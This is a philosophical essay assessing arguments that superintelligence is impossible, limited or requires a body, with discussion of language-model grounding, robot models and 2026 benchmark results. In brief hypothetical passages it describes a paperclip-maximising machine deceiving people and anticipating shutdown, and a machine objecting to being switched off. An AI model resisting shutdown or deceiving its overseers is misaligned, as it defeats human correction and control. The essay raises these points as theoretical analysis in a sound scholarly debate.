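Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, doubted that "smarter than humans" means anything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, he argued that intelligence consists of many separate abilities that no single scale can rank. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes from this that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly expected many kinds of artificial mind, each better than people in some ways and worse in others.

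His point about scales is fair, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. If one swimmer beats another at every stroke and over every distance, the first is better, even without an overall measure of swimming. Likewise, a machine that greatly outperformed people in nearly every field would be superintelligent, even without a single scale of intelligence.

Kelly therefore needs his further premise, that no mind can be excellent at everything. He takes it from engineering, where a design that does many jobs usually does each job worse than a specialised design. He notes that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a group can. This is a version of claim (b), that intelligence is capped at some level, and it bears on whether anyone can optimise a mind in every respect at once.

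Such trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, as in a penknife, which has room for only so many blades. But a computer can run a chess program and then a translation program without either getting worse, and its owner can add memory for a third. A collection of specialised programs could also act as one system, as Kelly himself expects. The trade-off is then that the system needs more hardware and coordination, which is claim (c).

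*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a more cautious case against a single scale of intelligence. It argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look easy to people, and that such failures alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Nor does an excellent IQ score show that a system has other abilities. This version keeps Kelly's many dimensions but drops his conclusion, allowing that a machine with a very uneven profile could still be far more capable than people overall.

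Kelly also asked why human intelligence should not already be at or near the maximum, since every other physical quantity has a limit. Chalmers had thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound. Many of the limits on human intelligence come from how people live and reproduce. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, and most of what a person learns is lost when they die. Engineers can give a computer more power and space, and can copy what one machine has learned to another. These differences remove the main reason for expecting machines to stop at the human level, though they don't show how much more intelligence the extra resources would produce.

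Some of Kelly's claims are more modest and would hold even if superintelligence arrived, which he conceded was possible. He argued that a mind running on silicon, without a gut or a human nervous system, would think differently from people, which is claim (d). He regarded this difference as the main advantage of AI. He also coined "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Against this belief, he argued that no amount of thought can replace experiments on cells that take months to grow.

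### A human brain in an octopus

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued that no brain is intelligent on its own. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive for more than a few days, because it is prepared for hands that grasp and a mouth that sucks. He also cited children who grow up in the wild, who do not acquire language or other human abilities, and people with exceptionally high IQs, who do not have exceptional power over their surroundings. He took the latter as a sign that the brain is not what limits them.

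Chollet therefore concluded that improving an AI's "brain" alone could not make it ever more intelligent, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not increase output if everything else stays the same. The AI's body and surroundings would have to develop too. He thought civilisation as a whole would eventually produce superhuman AI, but gradually. His position is claim (b) for a single machine, whose intelligence is capped by its setting, and claim (c) for civilisation.

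Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that some methods are still more general than others in the kind of world we live in, and he illustrated this with predictions about a coin:

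- One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. It does well only if the coin has that bias.
- A second uses a rule from the mathematician Laplace, (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. It can learn any bias.
- A person can also notice order. If the tosses go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while the person becomes nearly certain of each result in advance.

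Laplace's rule and the person both need evidence from the coin, so both depend on their setting, but the person succeeds in many more settings. Yudkowsky made the same point about the Moon, where people can survive and octopuses cannot, although neither evolved there.

He also questioned how much experience a more general mind would need. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, that would confirm that it needs experience, but the delay would hardly hold it back. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it was far better than any human player, despite the knowledge of the game that people had built up over generations. As for children in the wild, he pointed out that human infants have nearly always grown up among other people, so evolution could leave part of the mind's development to culture.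 It does not follow that an engineer would have to do the same.

Yudkowsky is right that needing some experience does not imply needing a great deal. However, AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than he suggests. It could play millions of games inside a computer because the rules of Go define its whole environment and a computer can reproduce them perfectly. A program meant to learn whether a drug works cannot create patients in the same way. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and more general problems, but a defender of Chollet can draw one at the point where a computer can no longer simulate the environment accurately and with little computation.

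Yudkowsky's most useful test is to ask whether an argument against superhuman machines would also rule out people. The cleverest chimpanzee also has a body, an environment and companions, but it would be wrong to infer from its achievements that no primate could reach the Moon. Chollet could answer that culture accounts for the difference, since a person who grew up alone in the jungle would not reach the Moon either. But chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn engineering. Reaching the Moon seems to have required both better brains and a richer culture, so Chollet has good reason to deny that the brain alone explains human achievement, but weak reason to think that improving it would make little difference.

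He also argued that self-improving systems usually progress steadily, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this kind of objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, arguing that Chalmers, Bostrom and others rely on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas tend to become harder to find. If he is right, the proportionality thesis fails, and the gains look more like the shrinking series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. His objection does not depend on emotion or bodies, and would apply equally to a robot with both. It also allows that a machine could reach superintelligence slowly.

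### Imagination, humour and a sense of self

Adriana Braga, who studies communication, and the physicist Robert Logan went further than Chollet or Kelly. In a 2017 essay, which they reprinted in *AI and the Singularity* (2020), they argued that no computer can equal human intelligence. Their argument is the plainest form of claim (a) and runs roughly as follows. Besides logic, human intelligence includes purpose, curiosity, imagination, emotion, humour, values and wisdom. These other qualities depend on a sense of self, which only a living organism can have because only an organism acts in its own interest. A computer has only logic, so it can never be as intelligent as a person.

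Braga and Logan used the history of zero as an example of what logic misses. The Greek philosopher Parmenides argued that "non-being" is a contradiction, and they suggested that this is why the Greeks, though skilled in geometry, never came up with zero. Indian mathematicians, who were more practical, needed a way to record an empty column on the abacus, so they made a mark for it. Braga and Logan concluded that new ideas come from imagination and that logic can only restate what people already know.

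The conclusion is too strong, even if the history is right. McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture by logic alone, and the answer was new to mathematicians although it was implicit in the axioms. Calling a computer a logic device describes its parts rather than its behaviour. The nerve cells in a brain follow the laws of chemistry, but it does not follow that people can think only about chemistry.

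Braga and Logan offered evidence from AI in use. When two neutron stars merged, a gravitational-wave detector in Washington State registered a signal, but the automated software found no match at the detector in Louisiana because a glitch there had made it discard the data. A scientist, Reed Essick, searched the Louisiana records by hand and found the signal. Braga and Logan inferred that AI "by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence". The episode is a good reason to check automated results, but one program's mistake does not establish a limit on all future programs.

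Braga and Logan's other examples show that the dispute is partly about the word "intelligence". When IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, they objected that it did not know it had won and did not celebrate, but neither lack affected its score. They acknowledged that they had chosen their list of qualities subjectively, and they accepted a reviewer's suggestion that they might be defining a "humane" form of intelligence. They feared that people would lower their standards for intelligence to suit machines and come to value imagination and kindness less. This concern is reasonable, but under their definition a machine could outperform people at everything and still not count as intelligent, so the definition gives no reason to expect a limit on performance.

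### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, drew the ideas of embodiment, emotion and culture together into an objection to superintelligence itself. She listed four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts about AI. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain, and her argument against it can be set out in steps:

1. In people, reasoning is closely connected with emotions, desires, a sense of self and a common-sense understanding of the world, and bodies and culture shape all of these.
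2. Nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and goals.
3. Bostrom and Russell imagine a machine that achieves its goal with superhuman ingenuity and a computer's speed and precision, but has no basic humanlike common sense.
4. It is therefore doubtful that such a machine could exist.

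Mitchell did not claim to have proved it impossible. She wrote that "It's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated," and in her conclusion she listed how far they can be disentangled as one of the field's open questions. She stopped short of claim (a), and her doubt concerns a particular kind of superintelligence. It does not apply to a machine that surpasses people and also has common sense and humanlike values.

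The evidence for the first step is mixed. Mitchell relied on research suggesting that many or all abstract concepts have a bodily basis, but the experimental support for this is weakest for abstract concepts. Damasio's patients reasoned well in tests despite their weak emotional responses, so some of the abilities Mitchell describes as connected can be separated even in people. But the patients' trouble managing their own lives fits her view that everyday judgement depends on the whole system.

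The third step combines a lack of common sense with a lack of humanlike values, but the two have different consequences. Mitchell has a strong case about common sense. A paperclip machine that did not understand people could not deceive them, buy a factory or foresee that someone would try to switch it off, so it would not be superintelligent. But Bostrom's machine could understand that people want to live and still go on making paperclips, just as a swindler can understand his victims' trust without returning it. To rule this out, Mitchell would need to show that a machine that understood human values would also hold them.

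### From human minds to all possible minds

The step from people to machines is the hardest to defend. As with Gros's argument about emotional control, the evidence comes only from related animals. Reasoning and emotion may occur together in them only because reasoning evolved in brains that already had emotions.

Engineers can sometimes separate functions that evolution has combined. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, whereas a propeller aeroplane gets lift from its fixed wings and thrust from its propeller. Intelligence may not be like flight in this respect, but the example shows that close integration in animals is weak evidence about what engineers can separate.

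Simple systems provide direct evidence that skill and goals can vary independently. If a programmer reverses the scores that a chess program gives to positions, the same search finds ways to lose instead of ways to win. In Legg and Hutter's theory, the reward comes from the environment, so a sufficiently general agent would learn to pursue whatever that environment rewards. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis need to show only that this independence is possible, and these examples suggest that planning itself does not rule it out.

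Mitchell's best reply is that a chess program is a poor guide to a mind with broad abilities. Its designers give it the rules and a clear objective, whereas a general intelligence has to work out its situation and what matters in it. People learn much of this because they are hungry, curious or fond of someone, so their goals influence what they learn. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might never learn enough about anything else to be dangerous.

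A defender can reply that the machine would have practical reasons to learn. Someone who wants only money may study the law, read rivals' letters and follow the weather because these help them make money. The same would be true of a machine with any sufficiently ambitious goal, provided that it could foresee what knowledge would be useful. That is a substantial condition, because people often pick up useful knowledge before they have any use for it. But a designer could address this by adding a general reward for learning something new, which is much simpler than a full set of human emotions.

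The objection is stronger as a claim about what engineers are likely to build. Suppose the only practical way to create a general intelligence were to train it on a vast record of human life, and it absorbed human attitudes along with human knowledge. Bostrom's thesis would still be true, because a superintelligent paperclip machine would remain possible, but it would have little bearing on the machines people actually built. Experiments on trained systems are needed to find out whether training has this effect, because evidence about human brains cannot settle the question.

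### Whether a mind needs a model of the brain

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith tried to prove impossibility where Mitchell expressed doubt. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) argues that:

1. Artificial general intelligence would have to match human intelligence, and the only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
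2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system are complex.
4. Therefore, artificial general intelligence is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own structure and depends on its history, so that its past behaviour is an unreliable guide to its future. Living things are complex in this sense, but a clock, despite its many parts, is not. Their conclusion is claim (a), which applies to human-level machines as well as to superintelligence.

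The computer scientist William Rapaport answered them in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He argued that they had shown at most a practical impossibility with present mathematics, not a logical one, and had not ruled out new kinds of theory. He added that a perfect model may be unnecessary and could even be unhelpful. Nobody can predict the weather exactly, but forecasters' imperfect models are still useful for several days ahead. Likewise, an emulated brain that diverged from the original after a minute might still think sensibly, since two people's brains also differ and both can think.

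The first premise is weaker still. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without emulating his brain, and Chalmers mentions artificial evolution and machine learning as routes to AI that need no theory of how people think. Landgrebe and Smith rejected such alternatives, arguing that a program that learns from examples works reliably only where new cases resemble the old ones, and that in human life they often do not.

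This is their best rejoinder because it leads to a testable prediction that learning machines should fail when the situation changes in ways their training did not cover. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 counts against a strong version of the prediction, although the rules within each game stay fixed. People also do badly when their situation changes enough. To establish a limit below human level, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people cope with such changes by means no machine can use, and the difficulty of modelling the brain does not show this.

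### What a lack of emotion means for risk

Mitchell calls some predictions about superintelligent machines "lurid", and if she is right, a machine like Bostrom's may never exist. But a system that doesn't surpass people in nearly all fields can still do serious harm in one area, such as finance or the control of a power station. A lack of common sense could cause such harm. For example, an automated controller with very little intelligence could cut off a hospital's electricity to meet an energy target.

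Humanlike emotion might affect both how capable a machine becomes and how it uses its abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine with emotion has a 20% chance of becoming very capable, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The overall risk is 2%. If a machine without emotion is half as likely to become very capable, but three times as likely to cause a disaster if it does, the overall risk rises to 3%. Critics who show that emotion helps intelligence have argued only that a machine without it is less likely to become very capable, and haven't addressed how likely such a machine would then be to cause a disaster.

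The second change is worth taking seriously because fear and pity often stop people from carrying out a plan that made sense when they began it. The patients in Shiv and colleagues' investment game kept betting after losses, which would have cost them money if the bets had been bad. A machine without such reactions would need something else to stop it, such as a limit its designers had set or a person who could interrupt it.

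Humanlike emotion would not guarantee safety either, since people with normal emotions start wars. Human values are imperfect, but Chalmers considers them less risky than unfamiliar ones, and he expects that machines based on human brains would probably keep them. Mitchell's list of connected attributes includes "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy". If these cannot be separated from intelligence, a machine that surpassed people would have them too, and it might object to being switched off for much the same reasons a person would.

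## From 2020: language models and robots test the need for a body

Blind adults can learn what other people know about colour, but they also hear, touch and move. By 2020 researchers had language models, such as GPT-3, that did none of these things. These models were trained only on text, so anything they got right about coconuts, kicking or pain came from language. Critics predicted where this kind of learning would fail, and later results provide evidence about several of their predictions.

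### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word yields only more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad thought symbolic AI programs were in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the result as meaning that depends on an interpreter, because the symbols mean something only to the people who use the program.

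The difficulty is easiest to see with simple words. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that his students cannot say what "red" means. Some reply that it is a colour, which gives only its category, and others mention wavelengths. A child who knows neither answer can still pick out red things, because the child learnt the word by seeing some.

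*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's solution. When an object leaves a pattern on the eye or the skin, the system keeps a copy, which lets it tell one object from another. It then reduces many such copies to the features that identify a category, such as horses. A name attached to those features is a grounded symbol. Once the system has a basic set of grounded symbols, it can combine them to form the rest, so "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes even to someone who has never seen a zebra.

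This solution requires contact through the senses, but only for a basic vocabulary, and it does not require hunger, emotion or a living body. In 2024 Harnad argued that training a language model on images as well as text does not provide this contact. In his view, it merely replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image one, because the images also reach the model as statistics.

### An octopus on the cable

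Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's argument to language models with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable on the sea bed. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

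The octopus manages small talk well because its replies only need to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it repeats something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!", and A may take this for a real answer. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here. When they gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

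Behind the story is a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs. Each pair consists of an expression from E, such as "Open the window!", and an intention from I that a speaker can use it to convey, such as getting someone to let in some air. To understand an expression is to work out the intention from it. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns from text alone sees one half of each pair and has, in their words, "a priori no way to learn meaning". They make the same argument about the programming language Java, where the meaning of a program is what it does with its inputs. A model that had read every Java program but had never seen one run would have only the code.

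This applies claim (a), that the thing in question is impossible without the missing ingredient, to meaning. Bender and Koller also expected any such system to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their argument is strongest if text holds only half of each pair. But much published code comes with tests that state what a program should return for a given input, and a recipe describes what happens to an egg in a hot pan. These passages are still only text, but their writers had run the program or fried the egg. The octopus had much less to learn from, since it could overhear only two castaways.

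Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, were more concerned with what to build next. They thought nobody could learn language from the radio, and they compared learning it from the internet to that. They ranked what a learner can access in five "World Scopes": a limited collection of text, the text of the internet, sights and sounds, a body that can act, and the company of others. They argued that the scope limits what a learner's words can mean, so more text would not make up for a missing scope. This is a version of claim (b), a cap at some level, and it implies that gaps should appear in the parts of meaning that come from perceiving, acting and dealing with people.

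### Whether text can reach the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that "grounding" had come to cover five different relations:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored images, sounds and movements to do with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
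| Epistemic | An entry about dogs in a database |

Only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world, because the other kinds connect one representation with another. This is also a problem for Harnad's own solution, since a stored image of a dog is itself a representation, and someone still has to explain what makes it an image of a dog.

Philosophers who study how brain states come to be about things largely agree on two conditions, neither of which explicitly requires a body. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system must have acquired it, through evolution or learning, because it carries that information. For example, natural selection kept some cells in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that responds when there is no edge is wrong,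 whereas smoke without fire is not wrong about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate reference from sensation by imagining an implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth. A network learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its word for "football" would be linked with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, so its sensorimotor grounding would be as rich as possible. Yet the network would have had no more direct contact with a football than a language model has, because both learn only from records of people's dealings with the world. The recordings would hold far more information than text does, but this is a difference of degree.

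Text seems to carry some of the world's structure. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names, each paired with the three numbers that computer screens use for that colour, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. GPT-3 then produced suitable numbers for colour names that were not among the examples. It had learnt how colours are arranged, like blind people who know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains how this could happen: people use words to refer to things, this leaves patterns in how the words occur together, and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relations inside the model.

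Structure alone can't settle what a word refers to. If a learner knew only that orange lies between red and yellow, it could swap red and yellow without contradicting anything it had read. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also consider how a model was trained. They argue that some models meet the conditions for reference, particularly those trained further on people's judgements of their answers. If the judges check the answers and prefer true ones, this training might keep the internal states that track the facts, much as evolution kept the edge detectors. But the judges may instead prefer answers that merely sound right. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such models' words can be about the world, not that the models understand anything.

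In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues more generally that a being could think without ever having sensed anything. He calls such beings pure thinkers. One example is Zoe, whom the philosopher Uriah Kriegel imagined as having conscious thoughts but no sensory experience. Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts could get their content from the inferences that connect them, and could still be true or false. If so, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it can't think.

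Pure thinkers are most plausible for subjects such as arithmetic, which depend mostly on inference. Chalmers grants that some philosophers will deny that pure thinkers could think at all, because they hold that content always comes from contact with the world. His argument also addresses only the lack of senses. Other objections to thinking machines, such as their lack of living tissue, consciousness or an intention to communicate, need separate answers.

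### Ratings of 4,442 words

These arguments leave open how much of a word's meaning text conveys. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They asked language models the same questions about 4,442 words that psychologists had earlier asked thousands of people.

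One set of questions covered qualities that have little to do with particular senses or movements, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. A second set covered how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and a third covered how much they experience it by acting with the mouth, hand, foot, head or torso. Someone rating "kick" might give a high number for the foot and a zero for smell. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

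The models matched people best on questions that did not involve the senses or movement, less well on questions about the senses, and least well on questions about movement. The models trained on images did better than the others on features related to vision.

The gaps fall in the order one would expect from Bisk and colleagues' scopes. This order also fits a weak form of Barsalou's theory, in which a concept includes traces of perceiving and acting as well as what people say. The result is harder to reconcile with the view that text conveys no meaning at all, because the models had learned a good deal about how people feel about things. Bender and Koller could answer that the models reproduced what people write about feelings, but that answer would apply to any written test, including one the models had failed.

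The comparison between models is less secure than the comparison with people, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images. The images are a likely cause of the gain, since it was in visual features in particular, but a proper test would train two copies of one model, only one of them with images. Training on images also doesn't give a model a body. The largest gap was in movement, and testing a model that had controlled an arm or a leg would show whether acting closes it.

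A model whose ratings match people's poorly can still perform tasks well. Blind people differ from sighted people on whether bears are bigger than cows, yet they reason equally well. A language model might misjudge how strongly people experience "kick" through the foot but correctly explain why a goalkeeper missed the ball. The ratings are therefore better evidence for claim (d), that machine intelligence is different in kind, than for a limit on what it can do. Newer models have also far surpassed the ones tested.

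### Scores without a body

AI systems are much further ahead on tasks they can do entirely inside a computer. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The same model scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, while the best models six months earlier scored less than 1%.

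The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. In January 2026 METR's table gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR says its present tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true figure could be much higher.

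These results contradict some earlier predictions. Dreyfus thought digital computers could handle difficult mathematical proofs only to a small extent. The results are also counterexamples to the claim that hard mathematics or a day's programming requires a living body. As early as 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult, which Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to get wrong.

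Bender and Koller's central claim survives because it was narrower, applying only to systems trained solely to predict text. The models with these scores were also trained on images, on people's judgements and on tasks in which they acted and received feedback on whether they had succeeded. A model that writes a Java program, runs it and reads the error message gets information about what the code does that reading code alone leaves out. The scores therefore show what a machine can do without a living body or limbs, but not what it could have learnt from text alone.

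### From pictures to movements

Mathematics and software are the kind of task in which Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect machines to excel. The physical side looks different. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. In OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, this works roughly as follows:

1. **Seeing.** The network cuts the camera image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers.
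2. **Reading.** It does the same with the words of the instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink".
3. **Choosing.** A language model processes both and predicts what comes next, as it would with text. Here the next items are seven numbers: three for how far the hand should move, three for how it should turn and one for opening or closing the gripper.
4. **Moving.** For each number the model picks one of 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

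In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) traces the abilities of such models to two stages of training. Engineers begin with a network that has already learnt from text and captioned images on the internet, then train it on recordings of real robots, which pair camera images and instructions with the movements that followed. The model therefore has some experience of acting, but it had most of what it needs to interpret "cup", "left of" or "gently" before it controlled an arm. Bakshi calls this a developmental inversion, because a child handles cups before learning the word.

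The inversion has worked better than a follower of Brooks would have expected. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested RT-2, a robot model built on a network trained on web data, in situations its robot training had not covered. It succeeded in 62% of them, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. Bender and Koller had said that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. A robot that picks up the right object, though nobody had shown it how to handle that object, has connected a word with a thing. Much of this ability probably came from captioned images, so the result is not evidence that a model could learn it from text alone, but none of the web training involved a body.

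Homes are harder, because every kitchen is different. The company Physical Intelligence (2025) reported in *π0.5* that its robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never been. With training data from about a hundred places, it did roughly as well as a version trained on the test homes. This is good evidence that such skills can carry over to a new home, but it doesn't show that the robot is reliable, since a robot can do as well in a new home as in a familiar one and still make mistakes in both.

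Robots score lower on longer chores. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes an entry, built on π0.5, that won a contest of 50 household tasks. It earned 26% of the available marks, including credit for partly finished tasks. The contest was simulated, and Bakshi points out that skills learnt in simulation usually transfer imperfectly to real machines. In 2026 Astra used real arms to stand three bottles upright in ten out of ten attempts, but this was a single short task at one table.

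These figures come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. They do show that systems better than most people at mathematics still struggle with chores most people find easy. A supporter of embodiment can reasonably say that machines lack something that bodies gave to people. An engineer can reply that the internet holds vast amounts of text but very few recordings of robot arms. Both explanations are consistent with today's poor results. If robots improve with more recordings as language models improved with more text, a shortage of data would be enough to explain the gap.

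### The positions in 2026

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They add that complex behaviour in animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with human behaviour, and that intelligence therefore did not begin with language.

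In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that the fact that every known intelligent being has a body does not show that intelligence requires one. The same objection applies to arguments from animals with emotions. They see staying alive as simply a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and argue that a sufficiently difficult goal in a digital environment could require just as much intelligence.

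The disagreement is partly about a word. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Fellous and colleagues also count simulated systems, provided they sense and act on their surroundings, keep an identity over time and generally have a body with physical limits. The two definitions sort machines differently:

| System | Ma and Narayanan | Fellous and colleagues |
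|---|---|---|
| Robot in a kitchen | Embodied | Embodied |
| Simulated animal in a simulated landscape | Not embodied | Embodied |
| Program that uses files and websites | Not embodied | Probably not embodied |

If a simulated animal became generally intelligent, Ma and Narayanan could say that it did so without a body, while Fellous and colleagues could say that its body made this possible. They disagree in substance only on the last row. Elsewhere, Ma and Narayanan refer to "virtual embodiment", which their own definition rules out.

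Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. They give no test for telling the two apart. If actual intelligence would let a machine do something that the simulated kind can't, the hypothesis is a testable claim about performance. But if machines with either kind would perform the same, the hypothesis sets no limit on superintelligence, which people define by performance.

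Bakshi takes a position between them, defending the moderate claim that a body provides ways of thinking that a machine could not get from language alone. Bakshi finds good evidence that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving, but concludes that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot reach general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". People are the only known example of general intelligence, so it is hard to distinguish what general intelligence requires from what people happen to have.

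Embodiment is one of Bakshi's 23 requirements, along with others such as causal reasoning and taking part in institutions. Bakshi argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others, and makes five predictions with conditions that would refute them. One is that no single advance will bring proportional gains in both bodily tasks and abstract reasoning within one generation of models. A model would refute this if its gains on the two kinds of test were within a factor of two of each other, using the same network without special training for either.

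This condition has a flaw. Suppose a new model raises its score from 96% to 98% in mathematics and from 20% to 40% in household tasks. The gains are 2 points and 20 points, so the prediction is not refuted, but only because mathematics had almost no marks left to gain. Bakshi allows testers to replace a test that has become too easy, and here they would need to replace the mathematics test before they began. The prediction also doesn't test the moderate claim directly. To do that, researchers could train two copies of a model, give only one of them experience with a robot, and compare their answers to questions such as whether a stack of plates will fall.

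Bakshi's example for the general argument has dated quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but models of that kind then scored about 20% or less on its successor. Bakshi takes this as a sign that models had used computing power to beat one test without closing the underlying gap. New puzzles still set models back, but for a much shorter time. Systems scored in single figures on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, whereas Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 came only six months after that test's release.

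### Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion rests on how they define intelligence. They say that an agent is intelligent if it has four properties:

- motivation, which means ranking some states of the world above others;
- the ability to predict what it will perceive;
- an understanding of cause and effect;
- learning from experience.

They argue that language models already predict well without grounding. The other three properties need grounding, because values have to come from outside the symbols and an agent learns about causes by acting and seeing what changes. But none of the three needs a physical body, since an agent can act and see the results in a digital environment. An agent without a body can therefore have all four properties and be intelligent.

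The argument is valid if the four properties are enough for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan argue that they are, because an agent with all four would satisfy each of five published definitions of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero, the program that learnt Go by playing against itself, arguably had all four properties, at least within Go. It preferred winning to losing, predicted who would win, worked out what each move would lead to and learnt from its games. Yet it fails one of the five definitions, Legg and Hutter's, because it could achieve goals in only one environment. It also does poorly by another, Chollet's, because it needed millions of games.

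Ma and Narayanan could reply that they mean the four properties in a general form, which would apply across many environments. This excludes AlphaGo Zero, but it also reopens the question they wanted to settle, because only evidence, not a definition, can show whether a digital agent can acquire all four properties in that form. Their examples of success without a body, such as chess, Go and predicting the structure of proteins, each come from one area. The 2026 scores support their case better, since one model now does well at mathematics, software and unfamiliar games.

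Ma and Narayanan's other conclusion, that grounding is necessary, does not follow from showing that four properties are enough for intelligence, since an agent might be intelligent without them. They add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, so an intelligent agent needs something more. This is plausible, but it shows that grounding is necessary only if every possible addition to prediction requires grounding. Chalmers's pure thinkers, if they are possible, would be intelligent without any contact with an outside world.

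They also describe an agent that earns money online by selling code and other services. A cooperative person transfers the money, proves the agent's identity and gets it past websites that block automated visitors. The agent has to supply all the ideas, so the example does show intelligent planning without a body. But the agent relies on a person's body whenever it needs one, much as the hospital program CONCERN relies on nurses' hands. How much this matters depends on the task, since running a ward would need far more such help than selling software, which needs little.

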